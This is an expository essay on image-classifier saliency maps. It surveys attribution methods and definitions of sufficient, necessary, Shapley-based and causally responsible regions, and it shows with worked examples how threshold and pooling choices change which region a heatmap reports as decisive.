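# Whether saliency maps can reliably identify the decisive region of an image

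## Image classifiers, saliency maps and the report of a single region

A saliency map, or heatmap, is an array that scores each pixel or patch of an image for its importance to one prediction of one model. The model is usually an image classifier, a program that has learned from labelled examples to assign images to a fixed set of classes. An attribution method computes the scores, and software commonly displays them as a colour overlay, with red over the highest-scoring pixels. Most people pick out the brightest area and report it as the reason for the prediction, rather than reading the overlay pixel by pixel.

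In vision science, "saliency map" has an older meaning: a map of which parts of a picture draw people's eyes first. Researchers can check such a map against eye-tracker recordings, but those recordings can't confirm a classifier's map, which describes a calculation. The two kinds of map can also differ widely. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) compared saliency maps from a model that answers questions about images with maps of where people looked to answer the same questions. Over 1,374 question-image pairs, the rank correlation was 0.136, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A low correlation is not in itself a defect, since a model may rely on evidence that people ignore.

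### What a classifier computes

From the pixel values $x$ a classifier computes one number $S_c(x)$ for each class $c$, the class score or logit. The top class is the one with the largest logit. A final step, the softmax, converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, and users read these as confidences:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

If the logits for sheep, cow and dog are 5, 3 and 1, the confidence in "sheep" is about 87%. If the cow logit falls to 1, that confidence rises to 96%, even though the sheep logit stays the same. A map that explains the confidence therefore mixes evidence for the class with evidence against the other classes. For this reason, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses logits. Other methods explain the confidence, so two maps of the same prediction may measure different quantities.

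Classifiers also differ in how they handle space. A convolutional network slides small learned filters across the image. In the network examined in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013), the first filters cover 7 × 7 pixels. Each later layer combines neighbouring outputs of the layer below, so the part of the image that can influence a given unit grows with depth. Between the filters, rectified linear units (ReLUs) set negative values to zero, and other steps shrink the grid by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a network common in this literature, still has a grid of 14 × 14 cells that correspond roughly to places in the image.

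Vision transformers work differently. They now dominate computer vision, according to *Does Explainability Transfer?* by Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026). The original design cuts the image into patches, turns each patch into a vector (a token) and adds one extra class token, which the network uses to make its prediction. In each layer, every token takes in a weighted mixture of all the tokens through a mechanism called self-attention, so a patch in one corner can affect a patch in the opposite corner from the first layer on. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, found that these networks gather global information early but still preserve spatial information. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) found that the main mixing happens at the end, and that after the last layer every patch position held the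 same information. Where that happens, a score for a token deep in the network does not necessarily apply to the image patch at that position.

### How attribution methods score pixels

An attribution method turns an image of $d$ values into $d$ importance scores. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that this problem has $d$ unknowns and only one known quantity, the prediction, so infinitely many sets of scores would fit. Every method must therefore make its own assumption about what importance is.

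The plain gradient takes importance to be sensitivity. Simonyan and colleagues approximated the logit near the image by a linear function and used the size of its coefficients, with the maximum over the three colour channels $k$ as the score of pixel $(i,j)$:

$$M_{ij} = \max_k \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_{ijk}} \right|$$

A gradient saliency map takes a single backward pass through the network to compute. However, it measures the effect of a tiny change, and a feature can matter a great deal even when a tiny change to it does nothing. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with one input, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, even though the output depends only on $x$.

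Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a straight path from a baseline $x'$ to the image. The baseline stands for the absence of information and is usually a black image.

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

With a baseline of 0, $x$ in the one-input network above now gets a score of 1, which is the whole change in output. The scores always sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 steps along the path bring the sum within 5% of that difference, and Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check that it does.

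Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how it is divided among the inputs. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients credits everything to $x_1$, while a method based on Shapley values, a rule for sharing costs in economics, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two results "somewhat subjective". The straight path is also a choice. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) restates their result that other paths between the same endpoints also satisfy completeness. The choice of baseline affects the map more visibly. With a black baseline, the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is zero for any black pixel, so its score is always zero. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) describes the same problem for maps multiplied by pixel values, which could never highlight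 a black ball on a white background even if the classifier recognised it correctly.

SmoothGrad itself addresses the speckled look of gradient maps. Smilkov and colleagues observed that the gradient can fluctuate sharply between images that look identical to a person, and proposed to average it over $n$ noisy copies of the image:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{1}^{n} M_c\big(x + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)\big)$$

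"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" describes a method that averages the saliency maps of many noisy copies of an image. Noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range gave the clearest maps, and using more than 50 copies changed little. The maps were judged by eye because there was no ground truth to compare them with. A clearer map is easier to read but not necessarily more accurate.

Guided Backpropagation, introduced by Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), also produces sharp pictures by altering the backward pass. At each ReLU, it sets the signal to zero if the unit's input was negative in the forward pass or if the gradient arriving from above is negative. Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the result is no longer a true gradient. The rule discards evidence against a class, and Selvaraju and colleagues found that its maps for "cat"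 and "dog" in the same photograph were nearly identical.

Grad-CAM, their own method, works on the coarse grid of a late convolutional layer. Let $A^k$ be the $k$-th feature map of that layer, with $Z$ cells. The gradient of the class score, averaged over the cells, gives the feature map a weight, and the saliency map is the weighted sum with negative values cut off:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

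For VGG-16, the map has 14 × 14 values. Software enlarges it to the size of the image, so the shape of its smooth blobs comes partly from interpolation. Practitioners apply the method to a vision transformer by rearranging the patch tokens into a grid, and the earlier caveat about deep tokens applies here too.

Occlusion is the simplest method that needs no access to the inside of the model. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over the image and recorded the output at each position. In one photograph of a dog with a ball, the top class was "pomeranian" for most positions. When the square hid the dog's face but left the ball visible, the top class became "tennis ball".

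RISE replaces the sliding square with thousands of random masks. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, define the score of pixel $\lambda$ as the expected output over all masks $M$ that leave it visible:

$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_M\big[f(x \odot M)\mid M(\lambda)=1\big]$$

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes this score as the mean prediction when a given pixel is included. The procedure makes each mask by enlarging and shifting a small random grid. Neighbouring pixels therefore tend to appear and disappear together, so an unimportant pixel next to an important one picks up some of its score.

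LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, first divides the image into superpixels, connected patches of similar pixels. It greys out random subsets of them and fits a linear model $g(z') = w \cdot z'$ to the outputs, where $z'$ records which superpixels remain. The fit minimises

$$\sum_{z,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

The factor $\pi_x(z)$ makes altered images count more the closer they are to the original. Each superpixel's score is its weight, and a limit on the number of non-zero weights keeps the explanation short. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", the presence or absence of superpixels cannot explain the label, because the tone covers the whole image.

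Attention rollout works only on transformers. Abnar and Zuidema introduced it for language models in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020). Each layer has a matrix $W$ of attention weights between tokens, and a residual connection that passes every token on unchanged. To account for both, rollout uses $A = 0.5W + 0.5I$ for each layer and multiplies these matrices from the first layer to the last. In an image model, the class token's row of the product scores the patches. On a small model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural, rollout at the last layer correlated at 0.71 with the effect of blanking out words, against 0.29 for raw attention. On a larger sentiment model its correlation with gradients was only 0.13, and Abnar and Zuidema advise caution in interpreting the weights. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026)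 notes that rollout estimates a token's contribution regardless of which class has the highest logit. It therefore cannot separate the evidence for "sheep" in an image from the evidence for "cow". Many newer transformers also lack a class token, and Nishankar and colleagues could compute rollout on only one of their eight networks.

### Pixels have no absence

Occlusion, RISE and LIME are described as hiding or removing parts of an image, but a classifier accepts only complete arrays of numbers, so these methods must replace pixels with other values. The replacement may be black, grey, a blurred copy of the original or something more elaborate. The baseline in Integrated Gradients serves the same purpose. Even "zero" is ambiguous, because it means black in raw pixel values but the average training image for a network trained on mean-subtracted data, like that of Simonyan and colleagues.

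Each replacement can introduce evidence of its own. Petsiuk and colleagues note that a classifier may confidently label an oval piece of image on a plain canvas "balloon". Blurring avoids sharp edges, but a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings, so the information remains available. Petsiuk and colleagues chose a constant value for removing pixels and a blurred image as the starting point for restoring them, partly because the blurred start gave every method higher scores. Sundararajan and colleagues warn more generally that an output may drop only because the altered image is unlike anything in the network's training data. Any test that alters a region measures the effects of the region and the replacement together, and Wang and colleagues consider the two hard to separate.

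### From a heatmap to a sentence

In one experiment, Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps to infer what a classifier had learned. They trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 image-search results for each. The classifier did well on further search results but reached only 82% accuracy on a separate test set. They concluded from the maps that the model "had learned to look at the person's face / hairstyle" and so had picked up a gender stereotype. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses to the training images, accuracy on a more balanced test set was 90%.

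Grad-CAM produced a coarse grid of numbers. People identified what lay under the bright cells and inferred what the model was doing with it. The retraining is good evidence that the data had a gender bias. It is weaker evidence that the model relied on the face and hair in particular, because the added photographs would also have weakened any cue from clothing or build. A map's appearance also depends on how the scores are displayed. Smilkov and colleagues report that a few extreme pixels can leave a map almost entirely black unless the software caps their values, and that the treatment of negative scores changes the picture considerably.

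Errors in a saliency map matter least in this sort of debugging, because an engineer can follow up a suggestive map with further experiments. Medical uses require more reliable maps. Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, and suggested that specialists might use the maps to decide borderline cases. In their example, the scores cluster on what appear to be lesions, positive around the rim and negative inside. Saying that the network relied on a lesion already simplifies that pattern. A highlighted area could also serve as evidence in a moderation appeal, for instance when an owner disputes a detector's decision to flag an uploaded review photograph as forged. The owner has no access to the model and little evidence other than the highlight.

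In all these settings, someone acts on the claim that the model based its decision on a particular area of the image. Can a saliency map reliably identify an area for which this claim is true? What would have to be true of the model and the image for the claim to hold for any area?

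## What it means for a region to be decisive

Saying that a model based its decision on a particular region can mean at least four things. The region may be sufficient, meaning that it produces the prediction by itself. It may be necessary, meaning that the prediction changes without it. It may make the largest additive contribution, meaning that it gets the largest share when a method divides the model's output among all regions. Or it may have the highest causal responsibility, a measure from the theory of causation that accounts for other evidence that could support the same prediction. These meanings can pick out different regions of the same image, so a claim that doesn't specify which one it uses may be true in one sense and false in another.

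Suppose a picture of a bird has four patches: A shows a wing, B the tail, C the head and D some sky. A classifier outputs "bird" if A and B are both visible, or if C is visible, and D has no effect.

$$f = (A \land B) \lor C$$

All four patches are visible in the original picture, and hiding a patch means replacing it with grey. There are only 16 combinations of visible and hidden patches, so a reader can check every claim about the example by hand.

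### Sufficient regions

A region $S$ of an image $x$ is sufficient if the classifier's top label stays the same when everything outside $S$ is replaced. In symbols, $N(x_S) = N(x)$, where $x_S$ is the image after the replacement and $N$ gives the top label. In the bird picture, the head is sufficient, and so are the wing and tail together. But the head plus the sky is also sufficient, and the whole image always is. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, therefore add the condition that no smaller sufficient region lies inside $S$. The minimal sufficient regions of the bird picture are the head alone and the wing and tail together.

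An explanation can be minimal without being the smallest possible. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) separates subset-minimal explanations, which contain no superfluous features, from cardinally minimal ones, which have the fewest features. If {A, B} and {C} are both subset-minimal, only {C} can be cardinally minimal. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, look for the smallest kind, the "smallest sufficient region", which is the smallest part of the image that alone allows a confident classification. In a photograph of several seals, it is a tiny area with part of one animal's face and whiskers. The classifier is over 90% confident that this fragment shows a seal, although Dabkowski and Gal think even a person would find it hard to recognise.

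Real photographs can have much the same structure as the bird example. In *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024) present ReX, a tool that searches for small sufficient regions. They applied it to a picture of a bus with a person standing in front of the middle. The rear tyre alone was enough for the label "bus", and so was the front tyre with a very small piece of the rear one.

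Keeping the prediction usually means keeping the top label, which can hide a large loss of confidence. A ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, labelled one photograph "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.60. Kelly and Chockler found a sufficient region for which the confidence was only 0.04, which can still be the highest value among a thousand classes. They therefore also define explanations that must keep at least a fraction $\delta$ of the original confidence. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) sets a similar threshold of 90% of the original score, with the rest of the image blurred. But a threshold alone can be too lenient. In *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023) argue that a region can pass a fixed probability threshold without making the class the top label, and that with a suitable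 threshold any combination of patches would count as sufficient.

Definitions also differ in what may appear outside the region. Most image tools replace everything outside it with one fixed value. Definitions based on formal logic are stricter. An "abductive explanation" must guarantee the prediction whatever the remaining features contain. In a photograph, those features could include a large dog pasted over everything outside the region, so a region may have to cover much of the picture to meet this definition. Chockler and colleagues decided against a definition of this kind because it gives much less intuitive results on images.

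Sufficiency is a poor criterion when a prediction depends on the absence of something. If a classifier gives a completely masked image the same label as the original, the only minimal sufficient region is the empty set. A brain scan labelled "no tumour" could easily be such a case. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) considers masking less appropriate for these scans and instead looks for a small change to the pixel values that would change the label to "tumour". This shows what the model would accept as a tumour, but it doesn't identify a region that supports the current prediction.

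### Necessary regions

A region is necessary if replacing it, while leaving the rest of the image alone, changes the label. This is the "but-for" test used in law. No single patch of the bird picture is necessary, because the head alone still produces "bird", and so do the wing and tail together. The minimal necessary regions are the head with the wing and the head with the tail.

Dabkowski and Gal call the smallest region whose removal prevents a confident classification the "smallest destroying region". In the seal photograph, it is much larger than the smallest sufficient region because it has to include the evidence for every seal. A similar difference is likely in any image that contains several copies of the evidence for its label, since one copy is enough to keep the label but all of them must be removed to change it.

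Whether a region is necessary also depends on which other classes the model can choose. In one of Kelly and Chockler's images, a ResNet-50 recognised a colobus monkey. After they masked a region that included the muzzle, the model changed its label to "guenon", another monkey. The rest of the image still contained plenty of evidence for a monkey, but the masked region distinguished two similar species. A classifier with a single class for all monkeys might not have needed it.

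Dabkowski and Gal would like a region to do well on both sufficiency and necessity. Kelly and Chockler require both, defining a complete explanation as a sufficient and necessary region that contains no smaller region with both properties. The bird picture has two complete explanations, {A, C} and {B, C}. The wing belongs to {A, C} only because hiding the head does not remove the label.

The region behind a prediction is much larger under the stricter requirement. Across three classifiers and three datasets, the sufficient regions that ReX found covered about 4% of the image on average. On the same images, ReX's complete regions, which also reproduced the original confidence, covered about 53%.

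### Additive contributions

Many heatmaps test neither sufficiency nor necessity. Integrated Gradients and methods based on Shapley values divide the model's output into shares. The Shapley value of a patch is its average effect when the patches appear one after another, taken over all $n!$ possible orders $\pi$:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\big[f(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - f(P_i^{\pi})\big]$$

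$P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of patches that come before patch $i$ in the order $\pi$. The sky never matters in the bird picture, so we only need to consider the six orders of the other three patches. The head completes the evidence in four of them (ACB, BCA, CAB and CBA), the tail in ABC and the wing in BAC. The Shapley values are therefore 1/6 for A, 1/6 for B, 2/3 for C and 0 for D. Integrated Gradients gives the same scores if the classifier's output is $ab + c - abc$ as the patches fade in together, with $a$, $b$ and $c$ rising from 0 to 1.

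On this map, the head has four times the score of the wing or the tail, yet hiding the head does not change the output. These results are consistent because the Shapley value averages the head's effect over many incomplete pictures, including those missing the wing or the tail, where adding the head does change the output. Deletion tests only the actual picture, where the wing and tail are both present.

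Methods that stay close to the actual picture fail in another way. Occluding one patch at a time gives every patch a score of zero, because no single patch is necessary. The plain gradient of $ab + c - abc$ is also zero for every patch when all are fully visible. Both maps would be blank, although the classifier depends on three of the four patches.

Nor do the shares reveal what deletion would do. Consider a stricter classifier that outputs "bird" only if the head is visible together with the wing or the tail:

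$$g = C \land (A \lor B)$$

Its Shapley values are also 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 and 0. But hiding the head now changes the label, and the head alone is no longer sufficient. A user who sees only the scores can't tell the two classifiers apart.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general result about methods whose scores satisfy completeness and linearity. Linearity means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then a feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a popular family of Shapley methods, have both properties. For model classes as flexible as ordinary neural networks, a user of such scores cannot be sure of doing better than random guessing at how the output responds when a feature changes near the given input. A positive score does not imply that increasing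 the feature increases the output, and a score of zero does not imply that the feature is unimportant.

The theorem concerns the worst case over all models in the class, so a particular trained network could behave better. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average in experiments on eight datasets, including image data. They attribute the problem partly to the baseline, which makes the scores depend on how the model behaves on inputs that may be far from the image. They recommend defining the question first, then answering it by running the model repeatedly on altered inputs.

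Shapley values can even give credit to features that belong to no minimal sufficient set, or abductive explanation, for a prediction. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), which calls such features irrelevant, examined all Boolean functions of four variables. More than 99% of the functions had an input for which an irrelevant feature received a non-zero Shapley value, and in 1.9% an irrelevant feature received the largest value. These Shapley values average over the possible contents of hidden features instead of using one fixed replacement, so a feature that matters only for other inputs can still receive a non-zero value. The sky in the bird picture receives a value of zero because it never affects the output.

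*Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) measured how often the highest-ranked features were sufficient for the prediction, using data about credit applicants and spam emails. It compared the SHAP ranking with one based on sufficiency, for sets of one to nine features. The sufficiency-based ranking was more informative at every size. Neither dataset contains images, but the comparison is relevant to heatmaps because their readers also infer the reason for a prediction from high scores.

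### Causal responsibility

Philosophers have long known that the but-for test fails when a backup cause would have produced the same effect. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) gives a standard example. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock hits first and shatters it. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so her throw fails the test, even though most people would call it the cause.

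Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed testing for dependence under altered circumstances, such as Billy not throwing. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* (2018, first published in 2004) used this idea to define degrees of responsibility. A part has responsibility $1/(N+1)$ if at least $N$ other changes are needed before the outcome depends on it. When a candidate wins an election 6–5, the outcome already depends on each supporter's vote, so each has responsibility 1. After an 11–0 win, five supporters would have to switch before the outcome depended on any remaining supporter's vote, so each has responsibility 1/6.

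Halpern later simplified the definition of a cause. Roughly, an actual cause is a minimal set of facts that would have to change together for the outcome to change, while other facts may be held at their actual values. After an 11–0 vote, for example, any six supporters together form a cause, and a single supporter is only part of one. The 2023 paper by Chockler and colleagues assigns each part of a cause a responsibility of $1/k$, where $k$ is the size of the smallest actual cause that contains it.

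For a classifier whose pixels do not influence one another, the actual causes of the label are the minimal necessary regions. In the bird picture these are {A, C} and {B, C}, so the wing (A), the tail (B) and the head (C) each have responsibility 1/2, and the sky has 0. Halpern applies the same formula to a prisoner who dies if B fires a gun that A has loaded, or if C, acting alone, fires a second one. In that story B does not shoot, so C alone is the cause. In the picture, the wing and tail together are enough for the label "bird", and so is the head, so the head has no more responsibility than the wing or the tail.

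A patch's responsibility depends on where the count starts. Chockler and colleagues define a "sufficient responsibility" that starts from a fully masked image and equals 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal sufficient region containing the patch. This gives the head 1, while the wing and the tail still have 1/2. But the pseudocode in the same paper counts how many patches must be removed before a given patch becomes critical, as did an earlier paper on the method, *Explanations for Occluded Images* (2021). That procedure gives all three patches in the bird picture 1/2. The difference affects which region a user sees, because ReX adds pixels in order of responsibility. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) explains that the first minimal set ReX finds is the one with the highest responsibility. In a three-way tie, the choice would depend on the order in which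 the program processes the patches.

Comparing the bird classifier with the stricter one shows how the definitions relate.

| | (A and B) or C | C and (A or B) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal sufficient regions | {A, B}, {C} | {A, C}, {B, C} |
| Minimal necessary regions | {A, C}, {B, C} | {A, B}, {C} |
| Complete regions | {A, C}, {B, C} | {A, C}, {B, C} |
| Shapley values of A, B, C, D | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3, 0 | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3, 0 |
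| Responsibility, from the intact image | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 1, 0 |
| Responsibility, from the masked image | 1/2, 1/2, 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 0 |

The sufficient regions for one classifier are the necessary regions for the other, and the two kinds of responsibility swap in the same way. The Shapley values and the complete regions are the same for both classifiers. Anyone who wants to know whether the prediction would stay the same without the head needs the necessary regions, or the responsibility counted from the intact image.

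### When more evidence changes the label

In the bird example, revealing more of the picture never removes the label. A classifier with this property is monotonic. Image classifiers are generally not monotonic. Kelly and Chockler show this with a photograph that a ResNet-50 labelled "ladybug". A small region was sufficient for that label, but when they added 20 more pixels from the photograph (10 according to the figure's caption), the label changed to "eft", a young newt. With the whole photograph visible, the label was "ladybug" again.

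Enlarging a sufficient region as a precaution can therefore make it insufficient. This can happen when an analyst expands the region to give it a tidier outline or extends it to the edge of a segment.

For a monotonic classifier, every sufficient region overlaps every necessary one. If two such regions did not overlap, hiding the necessary region would leave the whole sufficient region visible and the label would stay the same, so the hidden region would not be necessary. For a non-monotonic classifier, the two regions may not overlap, because showing other pixels alongside a sufficient region can change the label, as the ladybug example shows.

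A sufficient region and a necessary region may not overlap. Suppose the bird classifier is changed so that the sky cancels the effect of the head unless the wing is also visible. The classifier still labels the full picture "bird", and it gives the head alone the same label, so the head is sufficient. The wing is necessary because removing it from the full picture removes the label: the sky then cancels the head, and the tail cannot produce the label by itself. Two analysts could therefore report different patches as decisive, and both would be correct under their own definition.

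Stronger definitions restore the overlap. Kelly and Chockler prove that it holds for every classifier if a sufficient region must keep the label under every partial masking of the rest of the image. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) gives a version for continuous outputs. In this version, a region is sufficient if it reproduces the full image's prediction to within a tolerance $\epsilon$, and "super sufficient" if every region containing it does too. A super sufficient region must share features with every necessary one if $\epsilon$ is less than half the distance between the predictions for the full image and for an image with nothing visible.

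Monotonicity makes minimal regions much easier to find. If a classifier is monotonic, a program can try removing each patch in turn and stop when no single removal keeps the label. Without monotonicity, a region may lose the label whenever any one patch is removed and still contain a much smaller region that keeps it. Ruling this out requires checking every subset of the region, and the number of subsets doubles with each additional patch. Abductive explanations avoid this problem because a region that forces the prediction whatever the rest of the image contains still forces it when patches are added. Methods that only require a region to be sufficient with high probability do not have this guarantee. *MiSS* (2026), a method for classifiers of three-dimensional point clouds, tests regions against random perturbations and assumes that sufficiency is monotonic.

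### Decisive for a model, not for an image

Suppose every image in a dataset consists of two identical copies of a smaller image, side by side. One classifier could use only the left half and another only the right half, and both would be equally accurate. Żołna, Geras and Cho (2018), in *Classifier-Agnostic Saliency Map Extraction*, use this case to show why saliency maps differ between equally good models. A faithful map would highlight the half that each classifier uses.

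They call this an extreme case and think two good classifiers are unlikely to use entirely separate pixels in ordinary images. But even if the pixels differ only partly, which part of an image is decisive for its class depends on the model, and a region reported for one version of a model may not apply to the next. A third classifier might accept either half of the image. Each half would then be sufficient and neither would be necessary, even though the model is fixed.

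To find all the evidence that any classifier could use, Żołna and colleagues trained a masking network against many classifiers instead of one. Its localisation error, the share of images in which a box around the highlighted area did not match the labelled object well enough, was 36.1%, compared with 53.5% for a comparable network trained against one fixed classifier. This is a clear improvement for finding objects, but a map that suits many classifiers cannot show which evidence a particular one used.

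### The argument behind a single-region report

A report that goes from a heatmap to one highlighted region, and from there to the reason for a prediction, relies on five premises:

1. Pooling the pixel scores into regions preserves what the map says.
2. The map depends on what the model learned.
3. The region makes a difference to the prediction.
4. No other region does as well.
5. The answer does not hinge on arbitrary choices.

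Each can fail while the others hold. For example, if a segment joins the bird's head to the sky, even a perfect map of pixel scores produces a region that is half irrelevant. An edge detector, which doesn't use the model, might highlight the head. The region it marks would be sufficient by coincidence, and the map would probably look much the same for a classifier that had learned nothing.

The premises about pooling and about the map's dependence on the model concern how someone found the region. If those premises fail, a direct test of the region can make up for it. If a classifier still outputs "bird" when only the head is visible, the head is sufficient for that output, no matter how someone chose the region. Without such a test, any weakness in the map or the pooling also weakens the report.

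The appropriate test depends on what "making a difference" means. To test whether a region is sufficient, one keeps it and replaces the rest of the image; to test whether it is necessary, one replaces the region and keeps the rest. The head passes the sufficiency test but fails the necessity test. The earlier caveat about replacement values applies to both tests. Dabkowski and Gal warn that a patch of constant green may suggest grass and so raise the score for "giraffe".

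Calling a region "the reason" implies that no other region does as well. In the bird picture, the head is sufficient, but it is not "the sufficient region", because the wing and tail also suffice. Leaving out other sufficient regions can seriously mislead a user. In a photograph that a ResNet-50 labelled "tennis racket", Chockler and colleagues (2023) found three minimal sufficient regions. Two included part of the racket, each with a confidence of about 0.23, and the third was a piece of the player's shorts, with a confidence of 0.25. A report that showed only one of the racket regions would be accurate about that region, but the user would probably conclude that the model recognises rackets by looking at them.

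Producing a saliency map involves arbitrary choices at every stage: the attribution method, the baseline or replacement value, the way the software divides the image, and often a random seed. A different answer is not a concern when the choice changes the question. This happens, for example, when an analyst switches from testing whether a region is sufficient for the model's output to testing whether it is necessary. But if the reported region changes with a choice that doesn't affect the question, such as the seed, at least some of the reports do not describe the model accurately.

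## How a heatmap is pooled into regions

A heatmap for an image of 224 × 224 pixels contains about 50,000 scores. To report a single region, an analyst has to group those scores and choose one group. One way is to discard the low scores and keep the largest patch that remains. Another is to divide the image into segments, either superpixels or named parts such as "eyes" and "hooves", and average the scores inside each. These procedures usually don't run the model again, so any distortion they introduce remains in the reported region.

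### Thresholds and connected components

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced class activation mapping (CAM), the forerunner of Grad-CAM, and with it the usual way to draw a box from a heatmap. CAM works on networks that average each feature map of the last convolutional layer over the whole image and pass the averages to a single linear layer. Let $f_k(x,y)$ be the value of feature map $k$ at one grid cell and $w_k^c$ its weight for class $c$. Leaving out constants, the heatmap and the class score are

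$$M_c(x,y)=\sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y), \qquad S_c=\sum_{x,y}M_c(x,y)$$

The class score is therefore the sum of the cell scores, and adding up the cells in a region gives that region's exact contribution at the last layer. (Each cell still depends on a wide area of the image around it.)

To turn a heatmap into a box, Zhou and colleagues kept every pixel above 20% of the map's maximum, found the largest connected component (a group of remaining pixels that touch one another), and drew the tightest box around it. Once a pixel passes the threshold, its score has no further effect, because the component is chosen by area. The method found objects surprisingly well. With five guesses per image, the best network had a localisation error of 43% on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, even though it was trained without any boxes.

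The choice of threshold can change the region completely. Suppose a strip of six cells has the scores 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.3, 1.0 and 0.1. At a threshold of 20% of the maximum, the first five cells form one region. At 40%, the fourth cell drops out and splits the strip in two, and the largest component is the first three cells, which excludes the brightest one. At 60%, only the brightest cell is left, so this region has no cell in common with the one at 40%.

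Researchers still use different thresholds. *Region-CAM* (2025) sets 35% of the maximum and describes the procedure as common practice. *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025) uses 45% for radar images. On those images, a 30% threshold included too much background, while higher thresholds cut off part of the object. The best of three thresholds varied by image.

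Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, had already shown how much this matters when comparing methods. On a standard set of bird photographs, published localisation accuracy had risen from 49.4% with CAM to 62.3% with later methods. But when Choe and colleagues gave each method its own best threshold and the same number of annotated images for tuning, the five newer methods they tested showed no major improvement over CAM. In a revised metric, they also dropped the largest-component rule because it assumes that the object is large.

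Tuning the threshold on annotated images makes sense when the aim is to find objects. *CLARiTy* (2025) does this for chest X-rays, where a common benchmark uses two fixed thresholds that nobody had calibrated to the model or the data. For each medical finding, it fits five parameters of its box-drawing procedure on images where the finding's location is known. But someone who wants to explain a prediction usually has no images annotated with the region the model used, because nobody knows that region in advance. Annotated objects are a poor substitute because the model may rely on the background. Choe and colleagues give the example of a duck classifier that associates the label more strongly with water than with a duck's feet. No threshold can then separate the bird from the background. This is a failure if the aim is to find ducks, but a faithful map should highlight the water if the classifier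 does rely on it.

The rule for choosing among the remaining patches also affects the result. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (Qiu, 2026) compared three rules at a fixed threshold of 50% of each map's range: keep the largest component, keep the component that contains the map's highest score, or draw one box around everything above the threshold. The maps came from CAM, Grad-CAM and Qiu's own method, PACE, which multiplies a CAM map by a map of how unusual each patch looks compared with other X-rays. The table gives the share of 984 radiologists' boxes that the predicted box matched. A match required only that the two boxes' overlap be at least 10% of the total area they covered.

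| Rule | CAM | Grad-CAM | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest component | 52.7% | 56.9% | 63.6% |
| Component with the highest score | 52.2% | 56.1% | 42.0% |
| Everything above the threshold | 50.7% | 55.7% | 44.0% |

PACE comes first under the usual rule and last under the other two. Its maps break into scattered pieces, so the median box around everything above the threshold is 4.74 times as large as the median box around the largest component, compared with 1.31 times for CAM. Across thirteen kinds of map, the more fragmented ones also depended more on the rule, with a rank correlation of 0.90. However, many of the thirteen share ingredients, so they are not independent evidence.

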